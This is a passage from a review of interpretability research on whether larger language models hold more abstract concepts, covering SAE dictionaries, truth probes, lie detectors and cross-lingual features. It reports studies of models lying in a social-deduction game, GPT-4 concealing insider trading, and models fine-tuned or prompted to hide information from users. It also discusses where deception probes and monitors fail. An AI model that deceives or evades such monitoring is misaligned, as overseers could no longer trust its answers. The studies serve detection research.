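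Goodfire trained one SAE on layer 19 of the chat-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and another on layer 50 of the chat-tuned Llama 3.3 70B. Both were trained using LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations with chatbots. Each SAE has about 65,000 features; *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) gives the exact number for the 8B model as 65,536.

*Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) describes groups of features for biomedical knowledge, physics, programming, names and the sounds of words. Another group distinguishes precise types of behaviour, but the team had not yet verified that its features have different effects. The team also steered the model to talk like a pirate while it answered a question about the Andromeda Galaxy. At a strength of 0.5, the style changed completely. Most facts were correct at 0.6, many were wrong at 1, and all were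 wrong at 1.4. A language model that graded the answers for style and coherence still gave the answer at 1.4 a high score, so automatic grading can miss factual errors caused by steering.

Before publication, McGrath and colleagues at Goodfire removed about 30% of the features in the 8B model's SAE and about 3.5% in the 70B model's, which makes the two dictionaries hard to compare. These figures combine dead features with features the team considered harmful, and most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crime. If the 70B dictionary has more features on a harmful topic than the 8B one, the reason may be that Goodfire deleted fewer of them.

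### Newer sets for Qwen, gpt-oss and other models

*Qwen-Scope*, by Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), is the largest set from 2026 for models outside the Gemma family. It has SAEs for every layer of seven models: Qwen3 at 1.7B, 8B and 30B, and Qwen3.5 at 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B. The 30B and 35B models are mixture-of-experts models. All of the SAEs take the residual stream as input. Those for Qwen3.5 27B are for the chat-tuned version, and the rest are for base models. At each token, an SAE keeps only its 50 or 100 highest activations and sets the rest to zero.

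The Qwen team present the features mainly as tools for improving a model. In one example, a model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The researchers ranked features by their activity during the answer, found a strongly active feature for Chinese, and suppressed it, after which the model answered only in English. In another, they activated a feature for classical Chinese while the model continued a modern story, and the style became classical. These examples show that steering works on language and style, which are easier to recognise in a model's output than an idea such as deception.

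*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides SAEs that Qwen-Scope lacks, for the chat-tuned versions of Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B. They cover the attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream, and the training text is public. Adam Karvonen trained SAEs on one middle layer each of Qwen3 1.7B, 8B, 14B and 32B (Lin and Chanin, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). The one for the 32B model has about 65,000 features, according to Neuronpedia's *Qwen3-32B* page. Hanna and Ameisen had no transcoders for that model, and Karvonen's SAE only partly makes up for this because it covers a single layer.

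Andy Arditi published sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in 2025. Bartosz Cywiński trained one for a middle layer of Olmo 3 32B, from the research institute Allen AI. By November 2026, Neuronpedia also listed SAEs by David Chanin for Gemma 4 and Olmo 3 7B.

| Set | Models | Version | Layers | Features per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2: 2B, 9B, 27B | Base, and chat-tuned 9B | All for 2B and 9B; a few for 27B and chat-tuned 9B | 16,000 to 131,000 on Neuronpedia |
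| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | Base | All | 32,000 or 128,000 |
| Goodfire, 8B (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | Chat-tuned | Layer 19 | 65,000 |
| Goodfire, 70B (2024) | Llama 3.3 70B | Chat-tuned | Layer 50 | 65,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Both | All | 16,000 or 260,000; up to 1 million at four layers |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Qwen3: 1.7B, 8B, 30B; Qwen3.5: 2B, 9B, 27B, 35B | Base, except chat-tuned 27B | All | 32,000 to 128,000 |

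The 70B model is the largest in the table, but Goodfire's dictionary for it is one of the smaller ones and covers only one layer. Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary had about 500 times as many features and still lacked many rare concepts. The 70B model may therefore represent an abstract idea even if Goodfire's dictionary has no feature for it.

Comparisons between model sizes also depend on how each publisher set the number of features. Qwen-Scope's dictionaries for ordinary models have 16 features for each dimension of the residual stream, so the 27B model's dictionary is two and a half times as large as the 1.7B model's. If the 27B model appears to have more abstract features, the larger dictionary might be the reason. Gemma Scope 2 avoids this problem by using the same dictionary sizes for its 270M and 27B models. But if the larger model represents more things, the same number of features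 will capture a smaller share of them.

### Features for deception, flattery and security

Templeton's team searched Claude 3 Sonnet for features related to harm and published a long list. The published examples for open models are more scattered, and the size of the model they come from often reflects what the researchers chose to show. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* demo presents safety-relevant features from the chat-tuned 27B model only, although the release also includes dictionaries for the four smaller sizes. DeepMind's post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* also takes its example features from the 27B model. One line in the post attributes them to the 270M model, but they come from layers 31 and 53, and that model has only 18 layers.

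The announcement of Gemma Scope 2 shows a feature for online scams and fraudulent emails. It responds both to scams, with activity on "Nigerian Prince" and "defrauding", and to advice about them, with activity on "spot a scam". Claude 3 Sonnet's unsafe-code feature likewise responded to both flawed code and discussion of security flaws. Google DeepMind mentions sycophancy as a problem that the tools might help researchers address, but its example features are the scam feature and one for talking like a pirate.

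On Neuronpedia, a language model has labelled one feature of the 27B model at layer 16 "safety safeguards" and another at layer 40 "present significant risks". The tokens that the layer-40 feature promotes most include "safety", which fits the label, but also "athom", "biz" and a Gujarati word. Such a label does not establish that the 27B model has a concept of risk.

There is evidence that models of around 8B parameters contain one kind of safety-relevant feature. OpenAI had found features in one of its own models for a "misaligned persona", a badly behaved character that a model can take on. Arditi and Runjin Chen reproduced this in the chat-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with SAEs at seven layers of each, and Neuronpedia hosts the reproduction. So features of this kind do not require a 27B or 70B model. Google DeepMind nevertheless argues that tools for its 27B model are essential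 for studying behaviours that appear only at scale. Its example is a 27B model for cell biology that helped to discover a possible cancer therapy. Gemma Scope 2 does not cover that model, and the example concerns what a model can do, so it does not show whether smaller models have fewer abstract features.

### Testing deception labels on models that lie

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features labelled as deception are active when a model lies. It adapted Secret Hitler, a social-deduction game in which players try to work out who secretly belongs to the opposing team. The model reads an invented transcript of five rounds, then speaks in the sixth as the secret Fascist Leader, whose team wins if the other players elect the Leader president. The other players ask whether the model is a Liberal or a Fascist. It will probably lose if it admits its role,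 but it might win if it lies. A rule forbids lying in speeches, but nobody enforces it, and the new president can pardon a liar.

All 38 models that the researchers counted lied at least once. They included Claude, Gemini, GPT, Llama and Qwen models, some with fewer than 1 billion parameters. The political theme was not the cause, because all six models tested on a version about snails and slugs also lied. The prompt told the models to play ruthlessly and, in the main version, that winning was their only concern. The experiment therefore shows that models will lie when a game rewards lying and the instructions encourage it, but it is poor evidence of how they behave when nobody has asked them to win.

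The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and the researchers lost some records when a website closed. They report the lowest rate of lying for Grok 3, two trials out of ten, but according to a note on one of their charts, only two of the ten Grok trials remained. It is unclear whether Grok lied twice in ten games or whether eight results were missing.

DeLeeuw and colleagues used Gemma Scope for the feature test. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one feature, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. They refer to a "Gemma 2 8B", which does not exist, so the model was presumably Gemma 2 9B.

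They then tried steering Llama 3.3 70B in the snails-and-slugs game, using Goodfire's dictionary, which they mistakenly call LlamaScope. They found over 100 features with labels related to deception and turned them down to the lowest setting and up to the highest. The model, whose secret role was leader of the slugs, still claimed to be a snail. As a control, they turned down a feature for bananas, and the model stopped mentioning them, which showed that the steering itself worked.

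The researchers conclude that either the labels are wrong or the dictionaries do not capture what produces the lies. Both are plausible. A feature that responds to articles about political lies is not necessarily active when the model itself lies, and Claude 3 Sonnet's betrayal feature raised the same doubt. The model might also represent its false answer mainly as a move in a game, in which case a deception feature could stay inactive even if its label were correct. And if many features contribute to deception, suppressing any one of them may change little.

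Differences between the experiments may explain the apparent conflict between the steering result and the results for Claude 3 Sonnet, where boosting features for secrecy and honesty changed the model's behaviour. Templeton's team boosted features beyond their natural maximum in a few chosen cases. DeLeeuw's team mostly tried to remove a behaviour that the prompt strongly encouraged, and used a different strength scale and a much smaller dictionary. The honest answer also went against the goal the prompt had given the model. Their result is good evidence against relying on automatic labels to detect or prevent lies, and weaker evidence that Llama 70B lacks a feature for deception.

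Another labeling method might describe the features better. Lin and Chanin gave SAE features to an Anthropic tool that translates a model's activity into English, and it produced passable descriptions of some of them. They warn that the test was very unscientific and that the tool's output is sometimes made up. The tool is available for one layer each of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. A linear probe trained on known lies would not need feature labels.

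DeLeeuw's team got a more positive result when they ignored the labels. They wrote 149 prompts about insider trading based on an earlier experiment in which GPT-4 acted as a stock trader and concealed that it had used inside information. They sorted a 70B Llama's responses into those in which the model made the trade, those in which it found a trade but didn't make it, and the rest, which they called refusals. Most were refusals. They recorded the activity of all the features in Goodfire's 8B and 70B dictionaries and plotted it so that similar cases lay close together. In both plots, the responses in which the model made the trade clustered separately from the refusals.

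These clusters probably have little to do with deception, since carrying out an illegal trade is different from lying about it. The features that best separated the two groups in the 8B dictionary had labels such as "quantity fields in structured data" and "trade execution code patterns". A response that places an order contains a quantity and a refusal usually does not, so features like these could separate the groups by format. The researchers also chose the most discriminating of about 65,000 features using at most 149 examples, and some of that many features will separate the groups by chance. A stronger test would use the chosen features to predict the response to new prompts.

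The study also leaves open whether larger models represent deception better. Larger models seemed to lie more often, but DeLeeuw and colleagues write that their samples are too small to establish a trend. Small models such as Qwen3-0.6B were often confused about their role, so they may have lied less because they didn't understand the game. The two feature tests used different methods on different model families, checking for active labels in Gemma and steering features in Llama 70B. The insider-trading result was similar for the 8B and 70B dictionaries, and DeLeeuw and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the representations are robust across model sizes. But the responses came from a 70B model, so the 8B result may show only that a smaller model's activity differs between two kinds of text.

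Gemma Scope 2 would allow a cleaner comparison, since it has dictionaries with the same number of features for chat-tuned models of five sizes. Researchers could run the same game on each model and choose features by their activity during known lies, holding back some of the lies for testing. They would first have to check that the 270M and 1B models understand the game well enough to lie on purpose.

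## Are abstract features absent from small models, or missed by the tools?

Suppose a researcher finds a feature for deception in a 70B model's SAE dictionary but none in an 8B model's. The smaller model may lack the concept, or may represent it weakly or only in certain kinds of sentence. It may also represent the concept as well as the larger model does, but its SAE has no feature for it. The researcher can't tell these cases apart from the feature lists alone.

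### Why feature lists can mislead

Templeton and colleagues measured how much their dictionaries left out. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five most active features on the last token, and had the model describe what each one responds to. A person then judged whether any description was specifically about the concept in the prompt. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, and could name tens of streets in many of them, but even the 34-million-feature dictionary had features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The model must hold information about the other 40% that the dictionary missed.

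How often a concept occurs in text largely determines whether it gets a feature. The team took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often their names appeared in text resembling the SAEs' training data. Elements that come up often nearly always had a feature, while those that come up rarely did not. The frequency at which a concept has an even chance of a feature was slightly below one occurrence per N tokens, where N is the number of working features:

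$$f_{50\%} \approx \frac{1}{N_{\text{working}}}$$

In all three dictionaries, a concept had about an even chance of having its own feature if it occurred once in as many tokens as the dictionary had working features. For the largest dictionary, with about 12 million working features, that meant around one occurrence in 12 million tokens. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working features for the same chance.

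The rule comes from a single model. If it holds for others, a concept would need to occur about once in 65,000 tokens to have an even chance of a feature in Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens would then probably have a feature in Sonnet's largest dictionary but not in Llama's, even if both models represented it equally well.

Which features an SAE finds also depends on its training text. Sonnet's SAEs were trained on text very similar to Sonnet's own, so Templeton's team could not tell whether a rare concept lacks a feature because it was rare in the model's training text or in the SAE's. Goodfire's SAEs were trained on chatbot conversations, where some subjects probably come up much less often than in Llama's training text.

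A dictionary can also represent a concept through a combination of features rather than a single one. Templeton's team give the example of one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State. Together they identify New York City, but a search for a New York City feature would find nothing.

Dictionary size can also be measured relative to the width of the model. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, counts features per dimension of the residual stream. If Sonnet's stream has 12,000 dimensions, as GPT-3's does, its three dictionaries have about 83, 333 and 2,833 features per dimension. The poster's own team mostly used 2. Goodfire's dictionary has 16 for the 8B Llama and 8 for the 70B one, so the larger model's dictionary is coarser by this measure. The thread also mentions theory and experiments suggesting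 that the number of things a model can represent grows with the square of the stream's width. If so, even Qwen-Scope's constant 16 features per dimension would cover a smaller share of what a larger model can represent.

Enlarging a dictionary both adds new concepts and splits existing ones. Templeton's team found a group of earthquake features in the 4-million and 34-million dictionaries that had no counterpart in the smallest one, while the eleven San Francisco features came from splitting one feature. Counting features therefore mixes new concepts with split ones. Splitting can even make the concepts of the model with the larger dictionary look more literal.

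A dictionary also covers only the layers its makers chose. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at each of the 32 layers of the chat-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to separate true statements from false ones. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", the score was nearly perfect from layer 4. For equations such as 37 + 15 = 52, it was still only about 0.65 at layer 12 and peaked much later.

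The best layer to examine may also depend on model size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) studied 11 models from three families and found that information distinguishing a test from real use appears at different depths depending on model size. An SAE halfway through a 2B model and one halfway through a 27B model may therefore capture different stages of a similar computation.

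Labels are another weak basis for comparison. In the Feynman test, a feature for "mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" barely counted as a feature for Feynman. It would not have counted if the description had said "such as Richard Feynman". The 60% figure for London therefore depends partly on how a language model words its descriptions. The LessWrong poster also objects to naming features after the texts that activate them most strongly, because most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge.

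Finally, a concept may lie in the activity that the SAE fails to reconstruct, even if it accounts for little of that activity. Poulis's group measured how much of the variation in Llama 3.1 8B's activity at layer 25 lay along the direction that separates true from false. The share was 17% for simple statements about cities but only 1% for one-step equations, although their probe could still tell correct equations from incorrect ones. An SAE could miss a direction with as little variation as the one for equations, and its reconstruction error would barely change.

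### True and false statements

Linear probes avoid most of these problems because they need no dictionary, and researchers can run the same method on models of every size.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied how Llama 2 models of 7B, 13B and 70B represent whether a statement is true. They wrote sets of simple statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and made negated versions of some sets by adding "not". They first used activation patching to find where to look. While a model judged whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true, they swapped in activity from a run with Toronto in place of Chicago. Activity at the end of the statement, including its full stop, affected the verdict, so they focused there.

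In the 7B model, statements comparing numbers grouped by surface details, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated well for both "larger than" and "smaller than", but in opposite directions. In the 70B model, they separated along the same direction for both comparisons.

One would expect opposite directions from a model that represents something simpler than truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest close association as an example. Beijing and China are as closely associated in the false statement that Beijing is not in China as in the true statement that it is. A probe that relies on association will classify plain statements correctly and negated ones backwards.

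Probes also generalised better in the larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons were over 95% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark checked that the probes were not just detecting likely text. Among negated statements about cities, the 70B model tended to give true statements a lower probability than false ones (a correlation of −0.63). Probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on such sets.

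To test whether the models use these directions, the researchers added the truth direction to the activity for false statements. They scored the effect so that 0 means no change and 1 means the model labels false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. The direction derived from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 in the 13B model and 0.81 in the 70B model. But a direction derived from likely and unlikely text scored 0.70 and 0.68 in the same models, so a large effect on the verdict does not prove that a direction represents truth.

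Marks and Tegmark reported this steering test only for the two larger models. Their patching experiments included the 7B model, and its activity at the full stop also carried information about the whole statement. The 7B result is therefore better evidence that the model has a narrower representation than that it has none.

Later studies confirmed the trend but made size a less convincing explanation for it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested the probes on negated versions of those statements.

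| Model | Topics on which the probes worked for negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat-tuned | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat-tuned | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, chat-tuned | 6 of 6 |

The test was lenient, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted as a success. The 8B model did as well as the previous generation's 13B model, which suggests that training matters in addition to size. Chat tuning made a difference only at 70B.

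Bao's group also used only one layer of each model. For Llama 3.1 8B it was layer 12 or 13, depending on the version, and Poulis and colleagues' results suggest this was too early. In layers 4 to 10 of the chat-tuned model, their probe for plain statements about cities ranked negated ones almost exactly backwards (AUROC near 0), but by the middle layers it ranked them correctly. Around layer 12, a direction that reverses with "not" and one that stays the same were about equally strong. The choice of layer may therefore explain some of the failures that Bao's group found in the 8B model.

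Poulis's group found that probes for simple facts generalised well, including to negated statements, in all four of their models, which ranged from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. So a 2B model passed a test much like the one that Llama 2 7B failed. The number of parameters alone cannot explain this difference, but the cause is unclear, because the Gemma model is newer and Bao's group may have missed the best layer of the Llama model. In all four Gemma models, probes for simple facts generalised poorly to statements that require counting, such as those about how many of five cities are in Germany.

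*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) studied a still smaller model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B. On 45 pairs of true and false statements about common facts, a single direction separated them with an AUROC of 0.938, and a full linear probe reached 0.989. On 250 pairs about more obscure facts, the scores fell to 0.792 and 0.854. The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of these obscure facts, so the lower scores probably reflect, in part, facts it had not learned.

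The same model also shows how a test can make a concept seem absent. A direction that Vicidomini computed from plain statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other plain statements but only 0.079 on negated ones. A direction computed from both kinds scored 0.954 on the negated ones. Someone who tested only the first direction would have concluded that the 1.5B model has no general representation of truth.

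Even a one-layer model can learn to separate true statements from false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a toy transformer on text in which true statements tended to occur together, as did false ones. Knowing whether the text so far was true therefore helped to predict what came next. The model memorised individual facts within a few training steps and learned to separate true from false only much later. This suggests that the kind and amount of training can matter as much as size, although a toy model is weak evidence of how often this happens in real ones.

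### Lies by the model itself

Detecting a lie is harder than classifying statements, because a probe must detect whether the model represents its own answer as false. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe for strategic deception in Llama 3.3 70B caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and found an error in how the released code set the threshold. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

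Cooney's team then compared four lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Two were probes, one used the probabilities of the model's yes-or-no answers to unrelated questions, and one was another language model that read the reasoning and the answer. The researchers told each model to lie about trivia questions it had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. The rank correlations between model capability and detector performance ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 would mean the two rankings match exactly.

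However, Cooney and colleagues measured capability by a benchmark index, not parameter count. The index ranks Llama 3.3 70B below Qwen 3.5 2B, a reasoning model with 2 billion parameters. The trend is therefore good evidence that lies are easier to read in more capable models, but weaker evidence that they are easier to read in larger ones.

The study also shows that detection depends heavily on the probe. The researchers fine-tuned two 27B Qwen models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, where 0.5 is chance. The probe from Goldowsky-Dill's group fell from 0.85 on the trivia lies to 0.52 on the fine-tuned lies. A new probe, trained on the model's reply when asked whether it had lied, fell from 0.81 to 0.65. When a system prompt instead made the models hide the user's gender,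 the new probe reached 0.85, while the older one stayed near chance. The researchers tested both probes on the same models, so on that task the older probe missed information that was present. For the fine-tuned lies, it is harder to tell whether the probes failed or the models had not fully adopted the belief they were hiding.

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, offer what looks like the best evidence that a small model lacks an abstract feature. They had Qwen 2.5 models argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions, and trained probes to tell the two kinds of argument apart. Accuracy was at chance for the 1.5B model, under 70% for the 3B model, and 70% to 80% for the 7B and 14B models. But it exceeded 90% for a 7B model with extra training in reasoning, so accuracy can rise without a change in size. The 1.5B model was also worse at arguing deceptively when told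 to. An evaluator classified 66.5% of its arguments as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14B model. The researchers filtered the arguments, but the 1.5B model's may still have been worse examples of deception for training a probe.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), a lie detector scored 0.981 on a 1B model, 0.989 at 3B, 0.993 at 8B and 0.995 at 70B. The score rose with model size but was already close to the maximum at 1B, so a signal for the kind of lie tested is present even in the smallest model.

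Prompts may account for much of the difference between such studies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes and found that the design of the system prompt explained 70.6% of the variation in their performance, far more than the layer or the training data. Choosing the best single probe for all kinds of deception improved the AUROC by 0.032, whereas matching a probe to each kind after the fact improved it by 0.108. A small model may therefore score low because the probe was trained on a different kind of deception from the one being tested.

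The effect of size also varies with the concept. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.887 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.913 for Gemma 3 27B with probes that detect high-stakes conversations. That gap is small for models from different families that differ more than threefold in size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports a stronger relationship for evaluation awareness, the information that distinguishes a test from real use. Probe performance rose with size as a power law across four families, and size seemed to matter more than family. Small models therefore seem to have a weaker signal for this concept, at least of the kind that linear probes can read.

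In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ran four kinds of probe on nine models. In one test, the models worked as software agents, and in some runs they were instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside the user's. Every probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family. After each step, the researchers added a question about whether the agent had done anything it should not have, and the probe read the activity at the answer. Changing the wording of this question shifted the AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen 3.5 2B, but by at most 0.06 from 9B upwards. Using a single wording could therefore make the 2B model look much worse than it is, while hardly affecting the results for larger models.

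In another test, a hint led the models to give a different exam answer from the one they consistently gave without it. The researchers asked each model whether it would have given the same answer without help, and compared its reply with their most flexible probe. Both were nearly perfect for models of 9B and larger. At 2B both were less accurate, but the probe did better than the reply. So even the 2B model's activity contained information about the false answer that its reply did not fully reveal.

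## How does Claude 3.5 Haiku share concepts across languages?

In Claude 3 Sonnet, the Golden Gate Bridge feature was active on text about the bridge in every language that Templeton's team reported. A model could have features like that and still answer questions with separate machinery for each language. To find out what shared features do, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the same sentence in three languages:

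- The opposite of "small" is "
- Le contraire de "petit" est "
- "小"的反义词是"

Each prompt stops just after an opening quotation mark, so the next word has to be the answer. Haiku continues with "large" in English, "grand" in French and "大" in Chinese.

### The circuit for "the opposite of small"

The attribution graphs for the three prompts have the same outline. At the word for "small", features for small size become active. In the middle layers at the final token, features for antonyms become active and, together with the size features, activate features that promote words for "large". These features respond to text in many languages. Other features at the final token track which language the text is in. Some respond to an opening quotation mark in French, and others to the beginning of a French document. They activate features that promote French words for "large", and the model outputs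 "grand".

Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on the prompts in all three languages, but only 10 mattered enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. One possible reason is that several features have similar meanings, and a different one has the most influence in each language. The three circuits therefore match well when compared by group, such as "antonym" or "small", but less well feature by feature. The researchers formed these groups by hand.

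### Changing one part at a time

Lindsey and colleagues divide the computation into an operation (finding the opposite), an operand (small) and a language. If these parts are separate, it should be possible to change one without changing the other two. The team tested this by suppressing the features for one part and adding replacement features found with another prompt. The table below gives the strength of each change as a multiple of the features' normal activation.

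| Part changed | Suppressed | Added | Output, English prompt | Output, French prompt | Output, Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Antonym, −5× | Synonym, +6× | "little" | "minuscule" (tiny) | Chinese for "tiny" |
| Operand | Small size, −0.5× | Heat, +1.5× | "cold" | "froid" (cold) | Chinese for "cold" |
| Language | Original language, −5× | Another language, +6× | Chinese for "big" | English "big" | French "grand" |

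The researchers used English prompts to find both sets of features. They found the synonym features with "A synonym of 'small' is" and the heat features by replacing "small" with "hot". When they added these features to the French and Chinese prompts, Haiku still answered in French and Chinese. An English-only feature would have had no obvious way to produce "froid".

The three swaps are not equally good evidence about how Haiku normally works. In every language, the operation swap needed a steering strength of about 4× to change the output, and the experiment used 6×, so this swap has the usual weakness of steering far outside a model's normal range. The operand swap needed only 1.5×, which is much closer to normal activity.

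The internal effects of the synonym swap fit the graph. The features that promote words for "large" fell to 20% of their normal activity or less, while the features for "small" did not change. The encoders of the antonym and synonym features read somewhat similar directions, and their decoders write directions that are at most very slightly opposed, so suppressing one kind of feature is not equivalent to activating the other. The model seems to represent "give the opposite" and "give a word of the same meaning" as related instructions.

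### How "small" becomes "large"

The original graphs show that the antonym features influence the change from "small" to "large", but they leave out an important step because this influence runs through attention, and the graphs treat attention patterns as fixed. Lindsey's group suspected that some attention heads reverse the meaning of what they carry, but could not confirm this or explain why those heads would be active in this prompt.

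Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of the gap. A head decides where to look by computing a score for each pair of positions: the position that receives information (the query) and the position that might supply it (the key). The score depends on the residual streams at both. If SAEs rewrite both streams as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

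$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j \left(d_i^\top W d_j\right) + \text{terms for constants and errors}$$

Here f_i is the activation of feature i at the query position, g_j is the activation of feature j at the key position, d_i and d_j are the features' directions, and W is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. Researchers can rank the feature pairs by size to see which features made the head attend to the key position.

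Kamath's team found that a limited set of attention heads carries out the step from small to large in the French prompt. When they suppressed the "opposite" features on the query side, at the final token, "grand" became much less likely, and Haiku began to predict "petit" and French words of similar meaning, such as "faible". Suppressing features for adjectives on the key side, at "petit", had a similar but weaker effect. So the "opposite" features work at least partly by directing what these heads attend to. The team describe this experiment only for the French prompt, so it is unclear whether the same heads carry out this step in English and Chinese.

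Other heads in Haiku also work across languages. An induction head helps a model repeat a pattern. If A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, the head looks back at B, which makes B a likely continuation. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (*HeadVis*, 2026) used a tool for browsing attention heads and found looser versions that match words across languages, so a word can lead the head back to whatever followed its translation. Some match antonyms in the same way. They also warn that a head's behavior on a narrow task rarely matches its behavior across all text, so the heads in the "petit" prompt may do more than produce opposites.

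### Measuring the overlap

Besides the antonym example, Lindsey's group traced sentences about the colour of eggplants, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold, and again found shared features at the decisive step in each language. These features made up only 0.8% to 2.6% of the nodes in a graph, but 10% to 58% of the paths ran through them.

Hand-picked sentences cannot establish how common sharing is, so the team also ran a broader test. They took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. For each paragraph, pair of languages and layer, they divided the number of features active on both versions by the number active on at least one:

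$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose an English paragraph and its French translation each activate 100 features in some layer, and they share 40 of them. Together they activate 160 different features, so the overlap is 40/160, or 0.25. Some features, such as those for punctuation, would be active on almost any text, so the researchers ran the same calculation on unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. If an English paragraph and an unrelated French one each activate 100 features and share 10, the baseline is 10/190, or about 0.05.

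In both models the team measured, overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle. That fits the concentration of word-specific features in early and late layers, since words differ between languages. The team marked their charts in tenths up to 0.3, so even in the middle layers, most features active on either version were not active on both.

### The comparison with a smaller model

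Haiku had higher overlap than the second model, the 18-layer research model on which Ameisen and colleagues developed their method. The gap was larger for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese than for English and French, where both models had more overlap. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the more capable model generalises more across languages, especially between languages with different scripts.

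The language pairs that include Chinese are more informative. English and French share an alphabet, many names and many similar words, so a feature that responds to spelling could be active on a paragraph and its translation without representing meaning. This is much less likely between English and Chinese.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the research, reports that Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion of its features between languages" compared with a smaller model. This figure appears to come from the overlap measure. It is a ratio between two models, so it does not mean that Haiku shares most of its features. Anthropic also suggests that Claude can learn something in one language and apply it in another, but the overlap test did not examine this, so the figure does not mean that such transfer is twice as likely.

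The post also leaves out details that affect the ratio, including the pair of languages, the layers and whether Anthropic subtracted the baseline. If the larger model shares 40 of 100 features in each language, as in the earlier example, and a smaller model shares 20, their overlaps are 0.25 and 20/180, or 0.11. The larger model shares exactly twice as many features, but its overlap is 2.25 times as high. Subtracting a baseline of 0.05 from both overlaps raises the ratio to more than 3.

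Anthropic's post describes the result as an increase in "shared circuitry" with scale, but the overlap test records only which features are active, not which ones the model uses. In the antonym example, where the researchers checked both, twice as many features were active in all three languages as appeared in all three pruned graphs. They report the circuit experiments only for Haiku, so we do not know whether the 18-layer model also uses shared features to find opposites.

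It is also uncertain that size caused the difference. Two models of unpublished size cannot establish a trend, and these two also differ in fine-tuning. The smaller model may have learned less Chinese, either because it is smaller or because its training text contained less Chinese. Its features for many ideas might then fail to respond to Chinese text, which would reduce the overlap. All three languages are widely written, so the results may not apply to languages with little text online.

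The separate dictionaries add another uncertainty. Haiku's largest dictionary was three times the size of the smaller model's largest, and features split in larger dictionaries, which could divide one multilingual feature into an English and a French version. In the example with 40 shared features, splitting 10 of them this way would lower the overlap from 0.25 to 30/170, or 0.18, without any change in the model. Lindsey's group therefore call the generalisation they detect a lower bound. Splitting would probably lower Haiku's overlap, so it is unlikely to explain Haiku's lead. But a larger dictionary also adds rarer concepts, some of which may be multilingual, so the net effect is hard to predict.

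### Overlap and the length of the text

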